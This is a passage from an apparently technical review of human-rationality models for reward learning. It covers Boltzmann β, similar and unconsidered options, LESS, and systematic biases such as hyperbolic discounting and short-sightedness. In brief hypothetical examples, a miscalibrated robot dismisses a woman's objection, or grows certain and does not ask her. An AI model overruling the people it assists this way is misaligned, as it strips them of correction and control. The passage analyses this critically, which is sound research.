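In these simulations, assuming too high a β did more damage than assuming too low a one, so the paper advises designers to err on the low side. The simulations support this advice better than one of the paper's proofs, which has a gap. The proof claims that if the human never makes mistakes, the true reward function has the highest likelihood whatever β the robot assumes, but it leaves out the normalising constant, which depends on the reward function. In the hall at β = 1, for example, a walk round the rug has a probability of 0.67 under the woman's true rug weight of −2, but almost 1 under a weight of −20.

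The advice also assumes that the robot has no strong expectations of its own. With a uniform prior, a low β mostly keeps the robot uncertain, but in the washing-machine example a low β led the robot to dismiss the woman's objection. Underestimating β is therefore not generally the safe choice in an assistance game, where the robot can overrule the person.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, whose behaviour does not follow the Boltzmann rule for any β. One simulated person undervalued later rewards and overweighted the most intense moments. Average regret was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with a fitted β, compared with 0.05 for a robot that knew the biases exactly. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the improvement from fitting is fairly clear, but the remaining gap could be due to chance. Fitting didn't help with people who were too optimistic about their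 chances. For them, the best-fitting β varied more from one reward function to another, so a value from the calibration phase worked poorly on the next task.

### Choosing what to ask

The robot also needs β to decide what kind of feedback to request. In an experiment with simulated humans on grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful at first, while comparisons became more useful later for refining the estimate of the reward. But they treated every answer as a hard constraint, which assumes people make no errors.

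Ghosal and colleagues allowed for noise and found that demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when β was high, but comparisons were better when it was low, even if the person was equally noisy at both. A careless person giving a demonstration can choose among many options that reveal little about what she wants. In a comparison, the robot can leave those out and offer her two options that differ in an important way.

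In one test, the true values of β were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. A robot that assumed 1 for all three lost reward mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. When the assumed value was too high for every kind of feedback, misinterpreting the feedback mattered more.

A study with seven people gave similar results. Each participant provided five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. To make the demonstrations difficult, the researchers ran the game at six steps a second and had the agent keep sliding in the same direction if a participant didn't press a key in time. The robot fitted β on four of the reward functions and then tried to infer the fifth, which gave 35 trials. Compared with β = 1, fitting improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most when the robot chose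 its own questions (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. Since the 35 trials came from only seven people, these p-values may overstate the certainty.

The study shows that interfaces can differ enough in difficulty to justify separate values of β. It is weaker evidence that calibration would work at home, because participants played for points that the researchers had assigned. A woman may be more or less careful with her own rug than with coloured tiles. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how best to obtain β in practice, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that β isn't identifiable without a calibration reward.

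More recent papers differ on whether to use a separate β for each kind of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) defines its feedback model with a single β, while *MAVRL* simulates comparisons and demonstrations with separate values.

### Letting β vary within one kind of feedback

A person may also be more reliable on some questions than on others of the same kind. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β for individual comparisons of language-model outputs, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. A simpler approach, which the survey attributes to Christiano and others in 2017, assumes that people follow the exponential rule 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random. Every answer then has a probability between 5% and 95%, so a single answer can favor one preference over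 another by at most 19 to one. Under the exponential rule alone, with β = 3, choosing the straight route over the way round would favor a preference for the straight route over an equally strong opposite preference by about 400 to one.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives each state s its own β(s). The probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ β(s) × r(s)), summed over the states it passes through. This could describe a driver who is reliable on open roads but makes mistakes at junctions. Only the product of β(s) and r(s) affects behaviour, so we can't separate the two from one person's choices. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share the same reward but make mistakes in different places.

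The formula also makes crossing the rug look attractive when β(s) is low there, although a low β should only make the woman's behaviour there less predictable. Suppose β is 0 on the rug and 1 everywhere else, which is meant to represent carelessness only on the rug. Steps on the rug then drop out of the sum, so neither the dirt nor the distance counts against them. The three routes score 6, 4 and 2, and she walks straight across 87% of the time.

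Lerner's evidence is preliminary. In an illustrative example, the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model exactly in a small grid world. Lerner also planned to compare the model with ordinary Boltzmann rationality using recordings of 88 people playing *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, but reports that those experiments were not done.

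## Which options the human is assumed to choose among

An accurate β doesn't help if the robot has the wrong list of options. The Boltzmann rule's predictions change when a modeller adds an option, removes one or splits one in two, because the normalising constant sums over the whole list. This matters most when several options are nearly the same, or when the person never considered some of the listed options.

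### Red buses and blue buses

Gérard Debreu made the first of these objections in his 1960 review of Luce's book. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) describes his example as a choice between a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and the same symphony with a different conductor. Later writers used buses instead of music in the example.

Bierlaire's lecture slides *Nested logit* give the example of a commuter who can drive or take a blue bus. Both take equally long and the reward depends only on travel time, so the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of 1/2. The bus company then paints some of its buses red. The modeller now lists three equally good options, and the predicted share of car trips falls to 1/3, although nobody has a reason to stop driving.

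A more plausible prediction is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. But then adding the third option would raise the odds of the car over the blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which IIA doesn't allow. The Boltzmann rule satisfies IIA for every reward function and every β, so changing either can't fix the problem while the two buses remain equally good.

The rule goes wrong here because its derivation from random utility requires independent noise on each option. In this example the noise stands for everything the modeller left out, such as fares, comfort and how often the buses run. These are the same for both colours, so a commuter who dislikes the blue bus today will dislike the red one too.

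The nested logit model handles this by putting similar options in a group. The commuter first chooses between car and bus, then between colours. The probability of driving becomes

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^κ)

where κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 the noise on the two buses is independent and the answer is 1/3. As κ approaches 0 the buses become perfect duplicates and the answer approaches 1/2. Bierlaire also fits the model to 2,544 choices of airline itinerary, with the two kinds of one-stop flight in one group. The estimate of κ is about 0.55, and the ordinary logit fits significantly worse. With that κ, the car would get 41% of trips, so similar options in real data can fall well between the two extremes.

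### One path on the left and nine on the right

Bobu and colleagues argue that near-duplicates are normal in robotics, because a person can vary a movement continuously. Suppose a table stands in the middle of the kitchen, with a narrow gap on its left and a wide gap on its right. The robot's planner finds one path through the left gap and nine through the right, which differ by a few centimetres. All ten are equally long and the woman has no preference. The Boltzmann rule predicts that she will go right 90% of the time. With a finer grid, the planner might find 99 paths on the right, and the prediction would rise to 99%.

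The robot's inferences about reward also become less accurate. If the woman actually goes left half the time, a robot that assumes β = 1 must conclude that the left path is worth log 9 ≈ 2.2 more to her than any path on the right. If each step reduces reward by 1, the robot would then walk two extra steps to carry her tea past the left side of a table.

The robot also gives single walks too much or too little weight. Suppose it is inferring whether she prefers the left by 2 units or the right by 2 units. If there were one path on each side, a walk on either side would favour that side by 7.4 to one. With nine paths on the right, a walk on the left favours the left by 30 to one, while a walk on the right favours the right by only 1.8 to one. After one walk on each side, the evidence favours the left by 17 to one, when it should be even. Bobu and colleagues describe this as over-learning from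 demonstrations that have few similar alternatives and under-learning from those that have many.

### Weighting options by similarity

Their alternative, LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), adapts the attribute rule from Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer's *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (2014). Under that rule, a person first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks one of the options that have it. Suppose "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" has a value of 2. A traveller offered one bus and one train takes the bus 60% of the time. If she is offered buses in three colours and one train, she takes each bus 20% of the time and still takes the train 40%.

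Options can also partly overlap. In another of the paper's examples, one airline flies to two destinations and two rivals fly to one each. A traveller who likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about airlines picks the first airline 3/4 of the time against either rival and 1/2 of the time against both. Luce's formula, fitted to the two pairwise choices, would predict 3/5 for the choice among all three.

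Bobu and colleagues treat a trajectory's complete set of feature values as its single attribute. The person picks a set of feature values by the Boltzmann rule, then picks at random among the trajectories that have those values. If no two trajectories have the same values, the second step has only one trajectory to pick from, and the model reduces to the Boltzmann rule.

Since real trajectories rarely match exactly, LESS uses a graded measure of similarity:

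P(ζ) ∝ exp(β × r(ζ)) / Σ s(ζ, ζ′)

s(ζ, ζ′) = exp(−‖f(ζ) − f(ζ′)‖² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over all trajectories, including ζ itself, and f(ζ) is again the feature counts. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. In the kitchen, if the nine paths on the right have identical features and are completely unlike the one on the left, the sum is 9 for each of them and 1 for the left path. The model then predicts that she goes left half the time. If each pair of paths on the right has a similarity of only 0.5, the sum for each is 5, and the predicted probability that she goes left is 36%.

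### The evidence for LESS

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online to test the model and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and an equally short route on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same grid with two more equally short routes on the right, and 41% of them went left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicts 23% for the second group, while LESS predicts 47.5%.

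This differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). However, the test treats the 47.5% as exact, even though it came from only about 40 people. A rough calculation that allows for sampling error in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the Boltzmann prediction, so the study is suggestive but not conclusive. Participants also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicts.

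In simulations, the researchers generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and had a robot infer the reward using both models. The robot gave the true reward a higher probability when its model matched the demonstrator's. Using the wrong model therefore makes the robot's inference less accurate, but only data from people can show which model is wrong.

They also had 12 people guide a robot arm that was carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. An arm has far too many possible trajectories to list, so the robot approximated the normalising constant with a random sample. The researchers repeated the inference with ten different samples and measured how much the conclusions varied. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann rule with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the difference was not significant at 300 or 1,000.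 When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. The researchers think this is because a handful of demonstrations that had few similar alternatives dominated the result every time. Neither comparison measures accuracy, since nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

### Someone has to define similarity

LESS's predictions depend on the chosen features and bandwidth σ. Suppose that, in feature space, the paths on the right are 1 unit from each other and 10 units from the left path. With σ = 3, LESS predicts that the woman goes left 48% of the time. LESS treats no two paths as similar when σ = 0.1 and all of them as similar when σ = 100. In both cases, the similarity weights are practically the same for every path, so they cancel and LESS predicts 10%, as the Boltzmann model does.

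Bobu and colleagues automatically choose the σ for which the similarity function best describes the density of a sample of trajectories. As printed, their formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself. That term grows without limit as σ shrinks, so the best σ would always be zero. The standard fix is to leave each trajectory out of its own sum.

Choosing the features is harder. If path length is the only feature, all ten paths round the table are identical, and LESS again gives the left path a probability of 10%. The robot needs a feature for which side of the table a path takes, even though the side doesn't affect the woman's reward. In one simulation, the demonstrator judged similarity partly by two features that the robot didn't know about. LESS still inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann rule did, but Bobu and colleagues caution that this could fail if a missing feature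 made all the options look different to the person.

Gul and colleagues point out that whether two options are similar depends on the person. A red bus and a blue bus are duplicates for most commuters, but not for someone who cares about colour. They show how to infer which attributes matter to a person from her choices, if she chooses from a rich variety of option sets. A household robot is unlikely to see that variety, so its designer will have to guess which attributes matter.

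### Options the person never considered

Similar options distort the robot's inference even when its list of the human's options is complete. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study what happens when the list is wrong in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

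They classify these mistakes with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option across both lists is one the person considered, and B if it is only on the robot's list. The number is 1 if the robot's list omits some of her options, 2 if it adds options she didn't have, and 3 if it does both. B1 is impossible because a list that only omits options can't contain one she lacked. They also exclude cases where she picks something that isn't on the robot's list, since the robot could then detect the error and fall back on a safe default.

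The hall example can illustrate all five classes. Suppose the robot is comparing two possible rug weights, −2 (the human minds a dirty rug) and 0 (she doesn't), with β = 1. Her true weight is −2, and she takes the best of the routes she considers.

| Class | Routes she considers | Routes the robot assumes | Route she takes | Correct odds that she minds | Odds the robot calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
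| A1 | All three | Round, corner | Round | 7.4 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| A2 | Round, corner | All three | Round | 2.7 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| A3 | Round, straight | Round, corner | Round | 7.4 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| B2 | Corner, straight | All three | Corner | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| B3 | Corner, straight | Corner, round | Corner | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 2.7 |

In the last two rows, a box that the robot can't see might be blocking the way round. She cuts the corner because that is the cleanest route available. In B2, the robot thinks she turned down one cleaner route and one dirtier route, so it learns nothing. In B3, it thinks the only alternative was cleaner and concludes that she probably doesn't mind the dirt. After five such walks, the odds favour the wrong answer by about 150 to one. A higher β makes the error worse. At β = 3, a single walk gives odds of 20 to one.

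### Which mistakes did the most damage

Freedman and colleagues simulated each class in four grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava, running 24 trials per class. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration on her list, while the robot assumed she was Boltzmann-rational. Regret here is how much less true reward the robot earned than a robot with the correct list, so it can be negative.

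The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list usually didn't affect the robot's performance. The mean was 0.04 for A1, −0.04 for A2 and about zero for A3. It was 0.23 for B2 and 2.06 for B3, where the worst trial had a regret of 24.7. A few very bad trials therefore account for much of the B3 average. In these trials the person's demonstration can be the worst option on the robot's list, as in the hall, and the robot then infers the opposite of what she wants.

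A theorem explains why the results for A1 and A2 are mirror images. Suppose the person would give the same demonstration from either of two lists. The robot's loss from assuming the first list when the second is correct then equals its gain from assuming the second when the first is correct. If both mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero. The losses and gains don't cancel for a designer who always makes the same mistake, such as leaving out routes that only an agile person could take.

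Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal. The robot assumed the person could also choose a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person's best demonstration went through lava, so the robot inferred that the person had rejected the safe route. Assuming this one extra option led to a regret of 0.67.

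They suggest that designers should err towards a large list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. In the hall, adding the straight route to the robot's list turns B3 into B2, so the robot learns nothing instead of learning the wrong thing. The average benefit they found for A2 is too small to distinguish from zero with 24 trials, so the case for a large list depends mainly on avoiding B3. The advice also conflicts with the kitchen table example, because a longer list usually contains more near-duplicates. A designer who follows the advice needs some way to discount those near-duplicates.

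### When attention varies

The options a person considers can also change from day to day. Economists model this by assuming that she first notices a random subset of the options and then chooses from it. Some also assume that adding options never makes her more likely to notice an existing one, since a product that stands out in a small shop may go unnoticed in a supermarket. Such models do not appear to be common in reward learning, but it is easy to calculate what a robot gets wrong by ignoring attention.

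Suppose the woman always notices the two routes across the rug but notices the way round only half the time. At β = 1, she goes round on 33% of days, cuts the corner on 49% and walks straight across on 18%. A robot that knows each step has a reward of −1 for her, but assumes she always sees all three routes, will estimate the rug weight at about −1.2 instead of −2.

Adding attention to the model creates a new ambiguity. If the only options are the way round and the straight route, someone who notices both and has no preference would take each half the time. So would this woman, who values the way round 2 units more than the straight route, if she noticed it 57% of the time.

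Attention matters even more when the robot interprets silence. In the earlier off-switch example, the woman's silence favored the lower rug cost by about 109 to 1 if she was certainly watching. If there is a 10% chance that she was looking away, pressing the switch may not have been an option, and the ratio falls to 7 to 1. If the chance is 50%, it falls to 1.7 to 1.

Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot could look for unrealistic combinations of options and choices, then check its list of options with the person. In an assistance game, the robot might only need to tell her that the way round is clear. If she then stops cutting the corner, the robot can conclude that her earlier walks were better evidence of what she had noticed than of how much she cares about the rug.

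## Errors that are systematic rather than random

The Boltzmann rule treats errors as independent noise in each choice, so it can't represent a person who repeats the same mistake for the same reason. For example, a woman might cut the corner every morning because she hasn't noticed that the way round is clear. If she picks the worse of two options on most days, a robot that relies on the rule must infer that she prefers it, and more days of the same behaviour make the robot more confident.

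Researchers have modelled several kinds of systematic error. Most of these models change how the person works out what an option is worth but keep the exponential rule for the final choice.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

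Hyperbolic discounting models temptation by multiplying the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and time in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they count as $3.44 and $3.23. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

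Suppose Alice values a donut at 6 and lunch at a vegetarian café at 16, but discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. One donut store is three steps away. Another is four steps away, on the seven-step route to the café. At the start, the nearer donut counts as 6/4 = 1.5 and the café as 16/8 = 2, so Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the second store, the donut counts as 6 and the café, now three steps away, as 16/4 = 4, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her Naive because she didn't foresee this. Beth has the same preferences but is Sophisticated, so she knows she would give in. She takes a nine-step detour that avoids the second store, because the café then counts as 16/10 = 1.6, still more than the nearer donut's 1.5.

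Alice's walk makes no sense as an efficient plan, because if she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the nearer store. A model without time inconsistency can explain the walk only as noise, but the Naive model can use it to infer how much she values the café. If k is 1 and a donut is worth 6, the café must be worth more than 12, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 24, or she would have walked past the donuts.

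Evans and colleagues infer preferences, beliefs, impatience and β together, which allows for other explanations of a choice. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, for example, she may have thought it was open. They also keep the exponential rule, so some errors can still be random.

They tested the model against the judgements of people who saw the same walks. In one experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the donut store twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 27 participants (54%) agreed, which is compatible with an even split. An experiment with 120 people gave clearer results. After earlier evidence that the person liked the café, participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best of Beth's.

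These results show that observers explain behaviour in this way, but nobody knew the true preferences of the imaginary diners. The model also assumes that the undiscounted values are the real preferences and that impatience is the error. Most people would accept this assumption for a smoker who wants to quit. It is less obviously right for someone who enjoys smoking now more than she fears illness later, and her smoking record may look the same as that of the smoker who wants to quit.

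### Wrong beliefs about how the world responds

A person can also plan well with the wrong idea of what her actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model someone who follows the soft Bellman equation but uses her own beliefs about the physics instead of the true physics. They observe her performing tasks with known rewards and search for the beliefs that make her actions most probable. One task isn't enough, because the belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behaviour. They therefore use several tasks, or assume her beliefs are fairly close to reality.

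In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning with the true physics failed to recover the rewards of a demonstrator with false beliefs. It succeeded when it used the beliefs that the new method had inferred. Learning the beliefs and rewards together worked much less well.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, and played as though gravity were weaker than it was; the physics that best explained their actions was slower than the real game's. Reddy and colleagues used this inferred physics to build an assistant that worked out where the player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With its help, players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their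 intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that the model is useful, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. Slow reactions might also make a slower game fit their actions better. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help a player with slow reactions whatever she believed about gravity. The study with people also didn't test reward inference, since the goal was always to land between the flags.

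### Attitudes to risk

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) studies choices between a safe option and a gamble. It uses cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that shrinks large gains and losses relative to small ones, can give losses extra weight, and exaggerates small probabilities. The paper then applies the exponential rule to the transformed values.

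In their first study, 30 people recruited online imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most participants stopped whether the chance of the light turning red was 95% or 5%, although at 5% accelerating was the better choice on average. The two models predicted behaviour equally well at 95%, but at 5% the ordinary Boltzmann model did much worse, because it can never give the worse of two options a probability above one half.

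In another task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. The ten laboratory participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. If they valued R points at R^0.8, the stable tower would be worth 11.0 and the gamble 0.2 × 41.4 = 8.3. With β = 0.4, the exponential rule then gives the stable tower a probability of 75%. Applying the rule to the points themselves, with the same β, gives 40%.

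The robot that allowed for risk reached for the participant's cup less often, so the pair finished sooner and the arm moved a shorter distance. This result is stronger evidence than the measures of fit, because Kwon and colleagues appear to have fitted both models to the same choices that they used to score them, which favours the model with more parameters. They acknowledge that their model could overfit when data are scarce.

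Whether these participants made a mistake is also debatable. The gamble was better by only one point on average, and someone who cares less about the 105th point than the first has a good reason to refuse it. The researchers could call this choice suboptimal because they had defined reward as points. From this choice alone, a robot that has to infer the reward can't tell whether the person has a distorted view of the stakes or a reward function with diminishing returns. It needs to know which applies if it proposes a risky plan on the woman's behalf.

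### People still learning what they like

An assistance game assumes that the human knows her own reward function. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer when the human doesn't know it yet. Their example is someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers. A recommendation system that treats her early choices as noisy expressions of a settled taste will misread them. They point out that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration", because the noise describes a failure to pick the best option and doesn't depend on what she has yet to find out.

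One kind of learner follows the Boltzmann rule using estimated rewards that approach the true ones. Another is a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the woman is trying two teas, worth 1 and 2 to her. If she is a Boltzmann learner with β = 1, she eventually picks the better one 73% of the time. An observer who knows β can recover the difference in value, since log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. A no-regret learner eventually picks the better tea almost every time. The observer learns which one she prefers, but her choices might look the same if the gap were 0.1 instead of 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that copying a no-regret learner's previous choice is enough to find good actions, but that no method can guarantee accurate estimates of her rewards. A robot needs those estimates to decide, for example, whether the better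 tea is worth a higher price.

The result for Boltzmann learners depends on the human continuing to make mistakes at a known rate after she has finished learning. The paper contains theorems but no data from people, so it doesn't show which kind of learner is more realistic.

### What a known bias can reveal

If errors can make behaviour more informative, a biased person might be easier to understand than a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people, because researchers can't assign biases to real people or check their true reward functions. They started from the Bellman equation, which values a situation by the best available action's reward plus the value of what follows, and changed one part of it at a time.

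| Bias | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more or less certain than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more or less likely than they are |
| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses get a different weight from gains |
| Extremal | The most intense moment counts for more than the total |
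| Myopic discounting | Later rewards count for too little |
| Myopic planning | Rewards beyond a fixed number of steps count for nothing |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Impatience is strongest for the near future |

Chan and colleagues ran their main test on 20 randomly generated problems with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The robot was given the person's exact bias and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule after 3, 15 or 30 steps. They scored its beliefs about the true reward function by log loss.

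Given enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality. After 30 steps, a strong form of optimism worked best, followed by a distorted sense of control and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. A small grid world gave similar results.

In a driving simulation, a robot learned more about a driver's preferences when she planned less far ahead. She wanted to merge between two cars, and the robot considered four possible weights she might give to keeping up speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way under all four weights, so the robot learned almost nothing (0.004 out of a possible 1.39 units of information). When she planned only three steps ahead, she left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the robot learned 0.70 units.

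Chan and colleagues also prove that a Boltzmann-rational human's choices can fully identify a reward about which a perfect chooser's choices reveal nothing. Suppose one action is worth a positive whole number θ and the other is worth 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational human takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. But the theorem assumes that the robot knows these probabilities exactly. To distinguish θ = 5 from θ = 6 at β = 1, the robot would have to tell an error rate of about 1 in 150 from one of about 1 in 400.

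One proposal is to train people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. Like the teaching in CIRL, this helps only if the robot knows what the person is doing.

### A short-sighted walker

The benefit disappears when the robot has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a robot that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The resulting loss was much larger than the differences between biases when the robot modelled each one correctly. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior.

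One of their examples is a short-sighted walker in a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. Suppose the near reward is three steps away and the far one six, and each could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The robot starts by giving each of the 25 combinations a probability of 4%. In fact the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4. The walker looks only four steps ahead, so she heads for the near reward.

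A robot that knows how far the human looks learns that the near reward is worth something, but learns nothing about the far one. Its probability for the true combination, in which the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, rises from 4% to 5%. A robot that assumes β = 10 infers that she compared the two rewards and chose the near one. Under the true values, the probability of that choice would be about exp(−30). The robot therefore gives the true combination a probability of less than one in 100 trillion, and is 80% sure that the near reward is worth more.

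If each robot now had to fetch one reward for her, both would choose the near one. The informed robot's estimates are close, at 2.5 for the near reward and 2 for the far one, so it has a good reason to ask her first. The other robot is practically certain that the far reward isn't better, so it would not ask.

With β = 1, the probability of the true combination falls to 0.4% after one walk. This is far less extreme, but still worse than ignoring the walk. Some of the damage in the experiment may therefore come from fixing β at such a high value. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to a biased person's behaviour sometimes recovers much of the loss, but Chan and colleagues didn't include a fitted β in their comparison.

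A robot can benefit from even an approximate model of a person's bias. In many of the cases tested, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a robot that confused two kinds of short-sightedness. But the robot still has to know roughly what kind of mistake to expect, and real people have several biases at once.

### Noise drawn once per person

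A designer who can't name the bias might still expect it to persist. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, build this expectation into the exponential rule. They apply the rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. The person draws one policy at random and keeps it. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, as before, but a mistake she makes today is now evidence that she will make it again tomorrow.

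In one example, a commuter takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the robot already knows her reward function, the ordinary Boltzmann rule still predicts B on the fifth day because it treats each day's noise as independent, while the policy version predicts A.

The same thing happens in the hall. Suppose only the straight route (worth 0) and the way round (worth 2) are open, β = 1, and J is the average reward of one walk. A policy is then just a probability of going straight. The model also needs a starting distribution over policies, and Laidlaw and Dragan use one that favours consistent people over those who vary. With their setting, the predictions are:

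| Straight walks so far | Ordinary Boltzmann rule: goes straight | Policy version: goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 71% |
| 4 | 12% | 93% |

The policy version would also change what the robot infers about reward, which Laidlaw and Dragan leave to future work. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the woman prefers the way round by 2 or the straight route by 2. Under the ordinary rule, each straight walk favours the second possibility by 7.4 to one, so four of them favour it by about 3,000 to one. Under the policy version, four straight walks favour it by only 6 to one, and the ratio can't exceed 7.4 to one however many she takes, because the robot treats them as one habit observed many times. Inverse reward design lacked this protection when the designer overlooked the rug in five halls.

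Computing the distribution is difficult when there are many states. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers as input. Each list produces a different policy. They train the network so that the policies earn a high reward but remain varied. They train a second network to predict a person's next action from her earlier ones.

The ordinary Boltzmann model and the policy version were tested on recordings of pairs of people playing the cooking game *Overcooked* in three kitchens. The ordinary model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although cloning needed recordings of other people in the same kitchen and the policy version used only the reward function and up to three minutes of the current player's actions.

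Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, the Boltzmann model improved but remained worse than the other two, so its poor result came partly from failing to predict idleness. They chose the same β for both models so that the simulated players could still earn a reward, and didn't fit it to the recordings.

They then trained robot partners using each model and paired them with a simulated human that imitated the recordings. The partners trained with the policy version did better than those trained with the ordinary rule. But giving them a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference. This is surprising because the model's main advantage is that it can adapt to a particular person. The researchers suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train. Practising with a wide variety of partners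 may explain most of the improvement.

### Whether there is a fixed reward to infer

All of these models assume that the person has a reward function and that something distorts her pursuit of it. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) call for research on human models in several disciplines. They argue that noisily rational models are too simple and that human models should be personal, contextual and dynamic. The model in the taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues was none of these, since it gave every driver the same fixed weights. A designer could accept Lindner and El-Assady's criticism and still look for a reward function, using a different model for each person and situation.

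*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a deeper objection to the view that a system aligned with one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences, which is close to the definition of an assistance game. The paper argues that alignment research shouldn't treat preferences as basic, whether as an account of human values, as the thing to learn, or as the standard for how a system should act. On this view, a better noise model doesn't solve the problem, because when a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to be a non-smoker, someone still has to decide which desire a helpful machine should serve.

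*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interaction helps to create preferences as well as revealing them. Suppose the woman walks round the rug for 50 days. Her robot then starts cleaning it every evening, she stops minding the dirt, and she walks straight across for the next 50 days. If these are the only two routes, a robot that assumes one fixed reward function will conclude from the even split that she was indifferent between them all along, although she always preferred one or the other.

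A designer could let the weights change over time, and the robot's model would then describe the human's behaviour correctly. But the robot would still need a rule for whether to serve her old preferences or the new ones that its own cleaning caused. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences doesn't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. A CIRL game fixes θ at the start, so the robot can't gain by changing it. This also means the game can't represent a change that happens anyway.

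This is a strong objection to treating the inferred reward as a complete account of a person's good, but it has less force for small tasks. When a woman in muddy boots walks round a rug, "she would rather keep it clean" is a useful summary even if her preferences are layered and will be different in ten years.

### The case for a crude default

Defenders of the Boltzmann model can argue that it is useful without claiming that people really choose this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges the critics but says the model has proved useful in practice. The model needs one parameter, and a designer can apply it to a new task before collecting any data about the people involved. Richer models need more information. Reddy and colleagues had to watch people perform tasks with known rewards, while Kwon and colleagues' robot needed the probabilities and payoffs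 that its partner faced.

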